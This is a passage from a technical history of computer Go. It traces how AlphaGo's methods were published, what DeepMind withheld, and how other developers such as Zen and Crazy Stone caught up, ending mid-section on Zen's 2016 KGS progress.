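# How superhuman Go play spread from DeepMind to open and commercial programs

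## Go programs, AlphaGo and the meaning of superhuman play

Go is a two-player board game that originated in China more than 2,500 years ago. Players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 by 19 grid, aiming to surround more territory than their opponent. Stones stay in place unless the opponent captures them by occupying every empty point next to them. For decades, Go was the classic board game at which computers were weakest. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 international titles. At the time, no other program was close to its strength. By May 2018 several companies had programs that beat top professionals, and anyone could download two such programs for free.

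### Komi, handicaps and ranks

Black has the advantage of moving first, so White receives a fixed number of points, called komi. Komi was 7.5 in AlphaGo's matches, and the half point rules out a tie. A game with komi and no other compensation is called an even game. When the players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and places two or more extra stones, called handicap stones, before White's first move. The number of stones that gives both players an equal chance of winning measures the gap between them.

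Amateur Go ranks run from about 30 kyu for a beginner down to 1 kyu, then up from 1 dan to 7 dan. One amateur rank is worth about one handicap stone. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 dan to 9 dan (written 1p to 9p), with much smaller steps. A 9p is generally no more than two or three stones stronger than a 1p. 9p is the highest rank, so it includes both ordinary veterans and the best players in the world.

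### Where programs stood in 2015

Go is hard to play by brute calculation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, gives about 250 legal moves for a typical position and about 150 moves for a game, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. Chess programs stop the calculation early and score the position with a formula, but nobody had found a good formula for Go.

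The best substitute was Monte Carlo tree search. The program plays the game out to the end many times from the current position, using fast, partly random moves, and counts who wins. It keeps a tree of the positions near the start of these playouts, averages the results for each, and returns more often to the moves that have done well. Programmers improved the method with hand-made patterns, small arrangements of stones that suggest where a sensible player would move next.

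This brought programs to strong amateur level. The commercial programs Crazy Stone and Zen had reached 6 dan on KGS, an internet Go server, and the free program Pachi had reached 2 dan. Professionals still had to give them large handicaps for a close game, according to the list of matches between humans and programs at computer-go.info. In March 2015 Cho Chikun, a 9p, beat Crazy Stone at three stones and lost to another program, DolBaram, at four. Chou Ping-Chiang, a 6p, beat Zen twice at four stones and lost to it at five. In November Lian Xiao, a 7p, played DolBaram in a match where the handicap changed by one stone after each game. He won at four and five stones and lost at six. With so few games, the exact handicap needed is uncertain, but four or five stones is a fair estimate. In even games Zen was roughly a match for amateur 6 dans, beating one 2–1 and losing to another 3–1.

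AlphaGo closed that gap in one step. On a single machine, it won 494 of 495 even games against the other programs in DeepMind's own tournament. When it gave its opponents four handicap stones, it still won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen.

### How networks and search choose a move

AlphaGo kept the tree search but used neural networks to guide it. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the output is useful. AlphaGo's policy network gives each possible move in a position a probability of being good, which narrows the search because the program can ignore most of the 250 moves. Its value network estimates the chance of winning from a position, which makes the search shallower because the program no longer has to reach the end of the game to judge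 who is ahead.

To choose one move, the program repeats a short cycle thousands of times:

1. Starting from the current position, it follows moves down the tree. At each position it takes the move with the highest sum Q + u. Q is the average evaluation of that move so far, and u is a bonus for moves that look promising but have had little attention.
2. When it arrives at a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds it, and the policy network supplies a probability P for each move there.
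3. The value network evaluates the new position. The AlphaGo of 2015 and 2016 also ran a fast playout to the end of the game and gave the two estimates equal weight.
4. The program adds the result to the average Q of every move on the path and raises each move's visit count N by one.

When time is up, it plays the move with the most visits. The bonus is

u = c × P × √(total visits to the position) / (1 + N),

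where c is a constant, set at 5 in AlphaGo's first match against a professional. Suppose the search has passed through a position 100 times, and that evaluations run from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). Move A has probability 0.40, 60 visits and an average of 0.20. Its bonus is about 0.33 and its sum 0.53. Move B has probability 0.05, two visits and an average of −0.10, but its bonus is 0.83 and its sum 0.73, so the next visit goes to B. If B keeps scoring badly, its bonus shrinks to about 0.24 by the tenth visit and the search goes back to A. In this way an unlikely move gets a brief hearing, and a good surprise can still overturn the policy network's first guess.

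AlphaGo's strength came from a combination of parts. In the tournament that Silver and colleagues ran in 2015, the single-machine version had a rating of 2,890. Its rating was 2,416 without the value network, 2,177 without the playouts, and 1,517 when the policy network alone chose moves, without search.

### What self-play adds

The policy network of 2015 was first trained to predict the moves of strong amateurs, using about 30 million positions from games on KGS. Training on human games worked well for choosing moves but badly for judging positions. Successive positions in a game are nearly identical and share one result, so the value network memorised the games instead of learning to judge positions. DeepMind solved this by training the value network on self-play games, which the program plays against itself. The supply of human games is limited, but self-play can produce as many as computing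 time allows, so DeepMind could take 30 million positions, each from a different game.

In October 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, presented AlphaGo Zero, which uses no human games. One network with two outputs does the work of both earlier networks, and there are no playouts. Training rests on the fact that a search guided by a network picks better moves than the network does alone. The program plays itself, searching at every move. It then adjusts the weights so that the network's own move probabilities p come closer to the search's visit proportions π, and its evaluation v closer to the actual result z. In symbols, training reduces

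(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²,

where θ stands for the weights and the last term, with its own small constant c, discourages extreme values. The improved network makes the next search stronger, that search produces better games, and the cycle starts again. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement, describe the program as becoming "its own teacher".

The same procedure explains why the code does not play well without trained weights. AlphaGo Zero's network began with random weights, and with those the complete program, including its search, played at random. Training made it strong. The shorter of DeepMind's two training runs took three days and 4.9 million games at about 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasts 200 moves, one machine playing one game at a time would have needed about twelve years. Anyone who has the published method but cannot download the weights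 has to carry out a run like that.

### DeepMind's milestones

The table gives the dates against which one can measure every other program. The ratings come from the AlphaGo Zero paper.

| Date | Program and opponent | Result | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–9 October 2015, published 27 January 2016 | AlphaGo Fan v Fan Hui, 2p, European champion | 5–0 | 3,144 |
| 9–15 March 2016 | AlphaGo Lee v Lee Sedol, 9p | 4–1 | 3,739 |
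| 29 December 2016 to 4 January 2017 | AlphaGo Master v leading professionals, online | 60–0 | 4,858 |
| 23–27 May 2017 | AlphaGo Master v Ke Jie, 9p, ranked first in the world | 3–0 | 4,858 |
| 18 October 2017 (announced) | AlphaGo Zero v AlphaGo Lee, after 3 days of training | 100–0 | – |
| 18 October 2017 (announced) | AlphaGo Zero v AlphaGo Master, after 40 days of training | 89–11 | 5,185 |
| 5 December 2017 (preprint) | AlphaZero v the three-day AlphaGo Zero | 60–40 | – |

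Some of these results need qualification. Fan Hui also played five informal games at a faster pace and won two of them. Nearly all of Master's online games were fast, with 20 or 30 seconds a move for most of the game, which favours a computer, but the three games against Ke Jie were slow. AlphaZero matters more for learning chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go with one method than for how strongly it played Go. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) compared it only with the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, and they point out that Master and the final AlphaGo Zero had trained for about 100 times as long.

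### Reading an Elo rating

An Elo rating turns results into a scale on which only differences matter. If one player's rating is d points above another's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Equal ratings give 50%, a 200-point lead gives about 76%, and a 400-point lead gives about 91%. (Both AlphaGo papers print the formula with the exponential function instead of powers of ten, but their percentages fit only the version above.) DeepMind estimated that a 230-point lead, which gives a 79% score, corresponds to roughly one amateur dan on KGS.

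The formula can also be used to estimate a rating gap from a match score. AlphaGo Zero scored 89% against Master, which implies a gap of d = 400 × log₁₀(89/11), or about 363 points. The published ratings differ by 327 points, which predicts 87 wins in 100. These results are consistent, since a difference of two wins is well within chance. The ratings also come from a separate tournament played at five seconds a move, while the match allowed each side two hours. A score of 100–0 gives no specific estimate, because any sufficiently large gap would produce it.

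Ratings based on games between versions of the same program can be misleading. The versions share habits and weaknesses, so a small improvement can win nearly every game between them but help less against an unrelated opponent. Silver and colleagues acknowledge this in the AlphaGo Zero paper, explaining that they included the games against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in the calculation because AlphaGo's ratings otherwise came out "unrealistically high". Those ten games are too few to calibrate reliably a scale that extends 1,400 points above AlphaGo Lee. The ratings establish the order of the versions, but leave uncertain how many points separate Master or Zero from the best humans.

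### Superhuman play and the stages of diffusion

Superhuman play means winning almost every even game against the best professionals. DeepMind's researchers count AlphaGo as superhuman from its first matches, but a player with a 70% chance of winning each game could easily have matched its four wins in five against Lee Sedol. That result is good evidence that AlphaGo was at least as strong as the best humans. The first clear evidence of superhuman play is the run of sixty straight wins by Master, a later version of AlphaGo. A player with a 95% chance of winning each game would achieve such a run less than once in twenty attempts.

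A program can meet this definition and still play imperfectly or have weaknesses that opponents can exploit. Human players were finding such weaknesses long before neural networks. In 1995 HandTalk, then a leading program, took a 13-stone handicap and beat two players of about amateur 6 dan who hardly knew the program. Three years later, according to computer-go.info, an amateur 5 kyu who had studied its faults gave it 20 stones and won. Engines that beat every professional have also lost to opponents trained to exploit them, mostly because the engines misjudge the danger to a large ring-shaped group of stones. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Golaxy and Fine Art among those affected. Extra training against such attacks had not fixed the fault in KataGo, a leading open-source engine. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a new attacker won 56% of its games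 against KataGo's May 2024 network, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions a move.

Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first developer to others, and it has three stages. It starts with the *second developer* stage, when another organisation has a program of the given strength, even if no one else can use it. Next comes *open release*, when anyone can download both the code and the trained weights of a program that strong. The last stage is *consumer use*, when ordinary players can run such a program on a home computer or phone, or through a cheap service. One event can complete two stages, for instance if the first rival to reach the level publishes its code and weights the same day.

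The lag is the time from a DeepMind milestone to a comparable result elsewhere, so the milestone must be specified for the figure to be meaningful. A program that first showed its strength in March 2018 would be 24 months behind the Lee Sedol match, 14 months behind Master's online games and five months behind the announcement of AlphaGo Zero. Each milestone also requires a different strength, and matching the last would take a rating more than 1,400 Elo points higher than matching the first.

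## What DeepMind published and what it kept

Between January 2016 and December 2018, DeepMind's researchers published four papers describing the company's Go programs in detail. DeepMind also released some game records and a teaching tool, but it kept the original code, the trained weights and nearly all of the training games private. The papers differ widely in how much they could help an outside team build a similar program.

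### The January 2016 paper

In the first AlphaGo paper, Silver and colleagues give almost enough detail to rebuild the program. They describe the policy network layer by layer. It has 13 layers. In the version that played Fan Hui, all but the last had 192 filters, which are small pattern detectors that the network applies at every point of the board. The value network has almost the same design, with extra layers at the end that reduce the output to one number.

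The paper also lists everything that goes into the networks. A position enters as 48 planes, each a 19 by 19 grid of numbers. Some planes mark the stones. Others show how recently each stone was played, how many empty points adjoin a group, how many stones a move would capture, and whether a ladder (a zigzag chase that can run across the whole board) would work. In DeepMind's tests, the policy network predicted 47.6% of expert moves with the stones alone and 55.4% with all 48 planes. Adding the age of each stone was enough to reach 54.7%, but with search that version won only 34% of its games against the full one. A team short of time could use these figures to decide which inputs to postpone and estimate how much weaker its program would be without them.

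The training data came from human players on public servers. For the policy network DeepMind used 29.4 million positions from 160,000 KGS games, all by players ranked 6 to 9 dan. The fast playouts learned from another 8 million positions from Tygem, a different Go server. The pipeline then had four steps:

1. Train a policy network to predict the human moves. This took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs), chips that any laboratory could buy.
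2. Improve a copy of that network by letting it play earlier versions of itself, for 1.28 million games. This took a day on 50 GPUs.
3. Generate 30 million further games and keep one position from each. The original network plays the opening, the program makes one random move, and the improved network plays the rest.
4. Train the value network to predict the winner from those positions. This took a week on 50 GPUs.

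The paper doesn't give the time or hardware used for the third step, but the other three took about a month in total. It does give the hardware used for play. The single-machine version ran on 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, and the version that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. The paper also lists the search settings in a short table.

Some of the most useful content described what had not worked. The improved policy network from step 2 won more than 80% of its games against the original, yet AlphaGo played worse when the search used it. The researchers suspected that humans choose among a wider range of promising moves, which suits a search better. They also published error figures that could help another team recognise and fix memorisation in its own value network. The network trained on human games had memorised them, with an error of 0.19 on positions it had seen and 0.37 on new ones.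 When the training used self-play positions instead, the two errors were 0.226 and 0.234.

Readers soon noticed that they did not need the whole method. In *Paper discussion* on the Go forum Life in 19x19, emeraldemon sketched a smaller program that skipped steps 2 to 4 and used only the human-trained policy network, the fast playouts and the search. The post pointed out that, by DeepMind's own figures, this program would still be stronger than Zen or Crazy Stone. Its margin over Crazy Stone in those figures was nearly 500 Elo points.

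### AlphaGo Lee and Master

The program that beat Lee Sedol two months later was already different from the published one, and DeepMind did not describe it until 19 months after the match. Silver and colleagues then described it in a paragraph in the Methods section of their October 2017 paper. Its networks were larger and had trained for longer, but the more important change was in the games used to train the value network. In the 2016 paper, the policy network had played these games without any search. For AlphaGo Lee, the complete program played them quickly, with search, and DeepMind repeated the procedure several times as the program improved. This was a step towards AlphaGo Zero, and outsiders could not have learned of it from the 2016 paper.

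DeepMind wrote even less about Master, the version that won 60 online games in a row. It explained in one paragraph of the same paper that Master used AlphaGo Zero's network design, training algorithm and search, but kept AlphaGo Lee's hand-made input planes and playouts and began its training with human games. DeepMind reported elsewhere in the paper that Master ran on a single machine with four TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks. The paper does not give the number of self-play games, the length of the training run or the number of layers.

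Master finished its online games on 4 January 2017, but DeepMind did not publish its short paragraph on the program until 18 October. In May, after the match with Ke Jie, Hassabis and Silver (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo's next move* that DeepMind would publish "one final academic paper later this year". The Verge expected this paper to explain how DeepMind had built Master, but it was mostly about AlphaGo Zero. For more than nine months, other developers knew that a program could almost always beat the best professionals, but had no published account of how.

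### The October 2017 paper

AlphaGo Zero was stronger than Master and also much simpler to describe. It uses a single residual network, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it, so that very deep networks can still learn. The input shrinks from 48 planes to 17, with 16 showing each side's stones over the last eight positions and one showing whose turn it is. Programmers no longer have to write code to detect ladders or count captures. The network has 20 or 40 blocks with 256 filters in each layer, and Silver and colleagues specify every layer, down to the final 362 move probabilities (361 points and a pass).

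"Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" describes the training loop in detail. In each round, the best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself, with 1,600 simulations for every move. Training adjusts the network's weights on batches of 2,048 positions drawn at random from the latest 500,000 games. After every 1,000 batches, the new network plays 400 games against the best one and replaces it if it wins more than 55%. The paper also explains how to add randomness, so that the program does not keep playing the same game, and how to resign lost games early without giving up too many that it could have won. The 40-day run produced 29 million games, about six times as many as the three-day run.

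The paper does not give the value of the search constant c, which controls how readily the search tries neglected moves and which DeepMind had tuned automatically. It also does not give the number of machines that played the training games. Played one at a time, those games would have taken about twelve years. DeepMind finished them in three days, so roughly 1,500 must have been in progress at any moment. That required far more computing than most university groups could afford.

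The paper was also useful to anyone who already had a program of the older type, because a company could adopt the new network without changing the rest of its system. DeepMind trained four networks on the same games to separate the effects of its changes. Moving to a residual network added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. Even when trained on human games, the new design predicted 60.4% of the KGS test moves, compared with 57.0% for the best network in the 2016 paper.

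### AlphaZero and the 2018 pseudocode

Seven weeks later the AlphaZero preprint simplified the method again. Silver and colleagues dropped the 400-game test. They trained one network continuously and used its latest version to play all the new games. They also stopped using rotated and mirrored copies of each position, because the rules of chess and shogi are not symmetric. This time they stated the hardware, which was 5,000 TPUs to play the games and 64 newer ones to train the network.

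In *ELF OpenGo*, the account of Facebook's open reimplementation, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) trained small networks for 12 hours with and without the test. The AlphaZero version, which dropped the test, won all 100 games against the other. They attributed this to efficiency, because the machines no longer had to wait for one another.

The table sets the three recipes side by side. Some of the gaps come from the comparison by Tian and colleagues.

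| | AlphaGo, January 2016 | AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | AlphaZero, December 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep networks to train | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Human games | 160,000, plus 8 million positions from Tygem | none | none |
| Self-play games | about 31 million | 4.9 or 29 million | about 21 million |
| Simulations per self-play move | none | 1,600 | 800 |
| Chips for training | 50 GPUs | 64 GPUs | 64 TPUs |
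| Chips for self-play | not stated | not stated | 5,000 TPUs |
| Search constant c | 5 | not stated | not stated |

AlphaGo Zero's method saved human effort but used far more computing time than the 2016 method. The total numbers of self-play games look similar, but in 2016 the networks chose each move immediately, without searching. AlphaGo Zero ran a search of 1,600 simulations before every move, so a training game took over a minute.

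In December 2018 *Science* published the final AlphaZero paper with a file of Python-style pseudocode that outlines the self-play, search and training routines. The pseudocode supplies some of the missing numbers. The search constant starts at 1.25 and rises slowly as a position gets more visits, and the trainer draws on the latest million games. The file leaves the network and the rules of the game blank, so it does not run as it stands. It came too late to explain the first copies, since two programs that could beat top professionals had been free to download since May.

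### What replicators had to guess

Tian and colleagues compiled the fullest list of gaps, which includes the search constant and AlphaGo Zero's self-play hardware. They also found no value for the virtual loss in either the AlphaGo Zero or the AlphaZero paper. When many searches run in parallel, each one temporarily counts a loss for the moves it is exploring, which steers the others elsewhere, and the virtual loss is the size of that penalty. They could not find the number of recent games that AlphaZero trained on, though the pseudocode gives it.

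Another, less obvious gap concerned how the network learns from the later moves of a training game. AlphaGo Zero picks its first 30 moves at random, in proportion to the visits each received in the search, and after that it always plays the most visited move. The network learns to imitate the search, but the paper doesn't make clear whether it should imitate the full spread of visits for those later moves or only the most visited move. Tian and colleagues chose the full spread throughout.

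They tested some of their guesses. A search constant of 1.5 worked best among the values they tried in shortened training runs. For the virtual loss, they played several settings against their default of 1. A setting of 0.5 did about equally well. At 3, the value in the 2016 paper, the program won only 36% of its games, a loss of about 100 Elo points. Someone who copied the older number would therefore have had a weaker program that still worked. A few test matches were enough to find a better value, but testing search constants took more computation because each value needed its own training run.

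Tanksley and Wunsch (2019), in *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering*, take a harsher view of what DeepMind left out. They write that it provided only the general search and training algorithms, without the network architecture or the source code. They are wrong about the architecture for Go, which the October 2017 paper describes in full. More importantly, they argue that the code and final weights would have made the results several orders of magnitude cheaper to reproduce. They concede that the papers gave enough detail to build a similar system "with some assumptions", and the volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero, their main example, did so for chess.

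### What DeepMind offered instead

The games DeepMind released for Go players were of little use to rival developers. In May 2017 Hassabis and Silver announced 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself at full tournament pace, and the company published them ten a day. AlphaGo had played millions by then. Professionals studied the 50 games eagerly, but the games contain perhaps 10,000 positions, about one for every 2,800 in the human collection that trained the first policy network. In *AlphaGo vs. AlphaGo* (2017), on Life in 19x19, pookpooi wondered whether DeepMind had released so few to stop other programs from building on them. There is no evidence for that motive, though millions of games would certainly have helped other programs. In October DeepMind (2017) added a selection of AlphaGo Zero's games.

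The teaching tool followed in December 2017. SiliconANGLE's *Learn Go tips from Google DeepMind's champion AI, AlphaGo* (2017) describes a collection of 6,000 popular opening sequences, drawn from 231,000 human games and AlphaGo's 75 games against people. For each position, the tool shows the moves humans prefer, AlphaGo's choice, and AlphaGo's estimate of the chance of winning after each move. Because the tool contains only stored answers, a player could not use it to analyse the middle of a game or to play against AlphaGo.

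DeepMind did not release the program itself. Hassabis told The Verge in May 2017 that there were "complications", and no fuller explanation from him has turned up. The American Go Association told its members that the program would not be released but gave no reason. Tanksley and Wunsch assume that the work was commercially valuable, which is a plausible inference on their part. Release may also have required a lot of work. According to pookpooi, in *AlphaZero paper discussion (Mastering Go, Chess, and Shogi)*, Silver told a conference in December 2017 that making AlphaZero open source would take at least a year, if DeepMind decided to do it. That report is second-hand, and it leaves open whether the difficulty was the code's dependence on Google's internal systems or something else.

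Hassabis told The Verge that he was more than happy for others to use the research, and he and Silver wrote that they hoped other developers would "pick up the baton" and build strong Go programs of their own. He mentioned two that were already making good progress, Tencent's Fine Art and the Japanese DeepZenGo.

DeepMind eventually published a working reimplementation of AlphaZero, though not the original program, in OpenSpiel, its free library of game-playing algorithms. Birchfield drew attention to the code on a computer chess forum around the start of 2021, in *Deepmind releases AlphaZero code*. One person replied that it lacked the full training details and would produce only a weak AlphaZero. Another saw little use for it because the open chess program Leela Chess Zero had overtaken the original long before. The code was still useful to researchers who wanted a readable example.

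### The method or the proof

There are two simple explanations for how quickly others caught up. Either they learned how to build a superhuman Go program from DeepMind's papers, or AlphaGo's victories showed that it was possible and competent engineers worked out the rest. If the second is right, the copies would have come almost as soon even if DeepMind had published nothing.

The first wave of copying doesn't show whether the proof that superhuman play was possible or the published method mattered more. The Nature paper came out six weeks before the match with Lee Sedol, so every company that started work after the match had both. Many also had a head start. Research groups at Edinburgh and Facebook, and DeepMind's own researchers, had already published work on networks trained on human Go games. The main additions in the Nature paper were the value network and the way of training it.

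Master offers a better test, because for nine months other developers could see its results but didn't have its method. In May 2017, almost five months into that period, Hassabis put Fine Art and DeepZenGo at around 9 dan. That was a great advance on 2015, but 9 dan covers a wide range of players, and his estimate does not suggest that either program was close to matching Master's 60–0 record. The spectator who posted about the 50 games on a forum assumed that both had stopped improving. An offhand remark by a competitor and a spectator's impression are thin evidence, but they count against the idea that seeing Master win was enough for others to match it.

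The contrast between the 2016 and 2017 methods supports the same conclusion. Tanksley and Wunsch probably overstate how hard it was to replicate the first AlphaGo. They claim that attempts "really went nowhere" because large collections of master games were hard to obtain, and that this obstacle vanished when AlphaGo Zero learned without them. But Fine Art and DeepZenGo had clearly made progress, and the October 2017 paper gives the address of a public website with the KGS records, so the games were not hard to find.

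The number of things that could go wrong better explains the difference. The first recipe has three deep networks, two sets of hand-made patterns for fast play, and four training steps that depend on one another. If the value network memorises its games or the policy network comes out too narrow, the program still runs but plays worse, and a small team may spend months looking for the fault. The second recipe has one network and one training loop. It also suits volunteers, because self-play games are independent, so thousands of people can each contribute a few from home. Leela Zero, the best-known volunteer project in Go, worked this way. Tian and colleagues list four open-source programs that set out to reproduce AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero, and all of them appeared within about a year of the October paper.

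Better hardware, free software and two years of experience would have helped these projects whatever DeepMind published, so the published method does not explain all of the difference. Chess helps to separate the causes. Computers had been beating the best humans at chess for two decades, so people already knew a machine could do it. Yet volunteers began building Leela Chess Zero only after the AlphaZero preprint gave them a method and good reason to believe in it. By April 2018 the program had beaten a grandmaster.

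The idea alone was not much of a secret. In the same post about the 2016 paper, emeraldemon wondered about starting from random networks and training them only by self-play: "Would it ever get off the ground?" Plenty of people could think of the experiment, but very few could afford to run it on 1,500 machines and risk having it fail. The October 2017 paper showed that it did work, and that the program passed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. Other developers now had both the method and proof that this particular method worked, which told them much more than a victory over a champion alone would have.

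The published method seems to have mattered more than the victories, at least for the open programs. This is less clear for the companies that had started in 2016, since the public match may have persuaded their managers to fund the work. Without DeepMind's trained weights, other teams also had to train their own networks. Facebook used 2,000 GPUs to play its training games, even though it had DeepMind's published method. The cost has since fallen. In *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026), the AI researcher Eric Jang puts the price of rebuilding a strong Go program at a few thousand dollars of rented computing. He credits AI coding tools and also points to a 40-fold saving in training that the open-source program KataGo had achieved by 2020.

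### DeepMind's publication practice since

DeepMind has become more guarded about publishing its research. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing current and former researchers, that the company had tightened its internal review of papers and now held back "strategic" work on generative AI for six months. It still releases the weights of some systems, including its smaller Gemma language models, but not those of Gemini, its main commercial line. With the Go programs it explained the method fully but kept the weights, the reverse of what it does with Gemma. A six-month hold on the AlphaGo Zero paper would have delayed it from October 2017 to April 2018, by which time Leela Chess Zero was already playing grandmasters.

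## How Zen and Crazy Stone adopted deep learning

DeepMind's January 2016 paper was most useful to developers who could add neural networks to an already strong Go program. Zen and Crazy Stone had led computer Go for years. Their developers wrote no papers about rebuilding them, but they answered questions on forums and mailing lists while they worked. Most of the dates and hardware details in this section come from those answers, which also describe a few of the developers' mistakes.

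### The two programs in 2015

Yoji Ojima began writing Zen around 2005 as a personal project. Hideki Kato joined him in 2009 and wrote the code that spreads the search over several computers. According to an exhibition game poster from JSAI (2015), Japan's society for artificial intelligence research, Zen won 25 of the 28 tournaments it entered in 2011 and 16 of 20 in 2012. It ran on four linked PCs with a total of 30 processor cores. The publisher Mynavi sold a home version called *Tencho no Igo*.

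Crazy Stone was written by Rémi Coulom, a French programmer whose 2006 paper helped found Monte Carlo tree search. According to *Rémi Coulom's Home Page*, he was an associate professor at the University of Lille and has worked at Kayufu since 2014. The Japanese publisher Unbalance sold Crazy Stone.

Both programs still relied on random playouts and hand-made patterns. Coulom also used the patterns to remove bad moves from Crazy Stone's search, according to a 2007 description in *Crazy Stone*, the program's entry in a tournament database.

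A developer who wanted to copy AlphaGo could keep the search tree, the code that divides work among processors and the contract with a publisher. A policy network could replace the patterns with little disruption, because both rank the possible moves. Replacing the playouts was harder, because training a value network took millions of self-play games.

The common guess had been that it would take about ten more years for a program to beat a professional in an even game, according to *ディープラーニングを用いたコンピュータ囲碁* (2016), an article in the magazine of Japan's main computing society. In a blog post about Facebook's early network, the Go software company SmartGo argued that networks recognise patterns well but that Go depends on reading ahead. It estimated that evaluating one position with Facebook's network took as much computation as about 3,000 playouts. SmartGo concluded that Zen and Crazy Stone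 had nothing to worry about as long as Facebook and Google kept to general solutions.

### Crazy Stone adds a policy network

In *Game Over*, a mailing-list thread from the day of DeepMind's announcement, Coulom (2016) called the value network the paper's most original idea. He also congratulated his former student Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's main programmers. Kato replied that he had once imagined such a network but "didn't think such value networks can be trained in practice". Another developer, Hiroshi Yamashita, noticed that in DeepMind's figures, the full AlphaGo was rated about 1,200 Elo points above Crazy Stone.

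Seven weeks later, both programs had a network that suggested moves. Yamashita (2016), in *UEC cup 1st day result*, reported from a tournament in Tokyo on 19 March that Zen and Crazy Stone ran their networks without graphics cards, and that Crazy Stone had 24 processor cores. The Nature paper may not have prompted this work. The developers of CGI, a Taiwanese program in the same tournament, said they had started on their own network in December 2015, before the paper was published. Facebook's earlier work was also available. Tian and Zhu (2015), in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, opened by noting that a network could play Go without search.

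Coulom trained and ran the network entirely on ordinary processors, with his own code, because his graphics-card version had taken a long time to write and was not very efficient. He explained this in a message that Álvaro (2016) reproduced on the same mailing list. He found his code considerably faster than Caffe, a standard neural-network library, and suspected that Caffe's approach suited large photographs better than a 19 by 19 board.

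The new version of Crazy Stone was stronger than Coulom had expected. By mid-May, posting as Rémi in *Crazystone* (2016), a thread on Life in 19x19, he reported that it had reached 7 dan on KGS with four processor cores and two seconds a move. He had connected it to the server only to calibrate its weaker levels for the commercial release. Crazy Stone's earlier peak was 6 dan, so it had gained a rank on hardware that many customers owned. It went on sale for about $80 as *Crazy Stone Deep Learning*, and a buyer in the thread was analysing games with it by 17 May, less than four months after DeepMind's paper.

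In *Crazy Stone Deep Learning first impressions*, dfan asked how Coulom had set the weak levels, and another user answered with Coulom's posts. According to these posts, every level up to 1 kyu was a network with no search. Coulom had trained the networks to imitate games by weak players on KGS, and he was pleased with how human the mistakes looked. The network for the 13-kyu level had learned from 15-kyu players. dfan suggested that imitating thousands of players works like a vote, in which one person's blunder rarely wins. From 1 dan upwards, the program used tree search "as usual, except that the neural network makes it a lot stronger". Coulom did not mention a value network in these posts.

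Buyers soon reported weaknesses. One beat the 3-kyu level by 84.5 points after it pushed along the edge for several moves instead of capturing his stones in a loose ladder. Another complained that the program misjudged capturing races, in which two groups each try to capture the other first, when the groups had about seven or more liberties (adjacent empty points). A third had read elsewhere that even the 6-dan level could not follow ladders, and concluded that a player who aimed for ladders and races would reduce the program to 15-kyu strength.

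These complaints come from a handful of players and don't all describe the same fault. A level with no search is bound to miss some ladders, and the customer who won by 84.5 points thought the 1-dan level did not play that way. The complaint about the capturing race matters more because that user had let the program analyse the game for eight hours. He was also not the first to report the problem. Another customer remembered the 2013 edition showing a 99% chance of winning in a long race until the moment it lost. Random playouts handle such races badly because one side must fill in the liberties in the right order while the other does nothing useful, and a policy network does not change how a playout ends. If Crazy Stone still judged positions by playouts alone, it would have kept this weakness after adding the new network.

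### DeepZenGo

The media company Dwango launched the DeepZenGo project around Ojima and Kato on 1 March 2016, with the cooperation of the Nihon Ki-in, Japan's main professional Go association, according to *Zenに関するおすすめ記事*, a Japanese engineering news page from fabcross for エンジニア. In *Deep Zen Go*, the fullest account in English, pookpooi passed on another user's translation of the press conference, according to which Ojima had approached Dwango because he lacked the resources for deep learning and needed servers. Dwango assigned its own deep-learning specialist. The developer of Ponanza, a leading shogi program, also joined, as did a research group at the University of Tokyo, whose Matsuo Lab later said it helped develop the program.

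The Zen team aimed to beat AlphaGo within six to twelve months. It estimated AlphaGo's lead at 500 Elo points and hoped to gain 400 from better pattern recognition and 200 from other changes. Eight days later, a new version of AlphaGo, which DeepMind eventually rated about 600 points above the one in its paper, began its match with Lee Sedol. If the team's estimate referred to the version in the paper, Zen could have gained all 600 points the team hoped for and still been roughly 500 behind.

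Zen's public progress is easiest to follow on KGS. The table includes Crazy Stone for comparison.

| Date in 2016 | Program | Hardware | Networks | KGS rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Zen | 24 cores | policy (in use by 19 March) | 7 dan |
| by mid-May | Crazy Stone | 4 cores, 2 seconds a move | policy | 7 dan |
| July | Zen | not stated | probably policy only | 8 dan |
| 29 August | Zen 12.1 | 2 processors, 4 graphics cards | policy and value | 8 dan |
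| 11 September | Zen | same server | policy and value | 9 dan |

Zen's value network appeared in late August. In *Zen19K 8d*, yoyoma (2016) relayed a message from the team in the KGS chat saying that version 12.1 had one, and copied the account's description of its hardware, a Dwango server with four Titan X cards. Six days earlier, according to computer-go.info, Zen had played an exhibition game without a value network or a graphics card. Both reports can be true, since the team may have taken an older or more portable version to the exhibition. Together they date the value network's first public use to within a week, but they don't show when training began.

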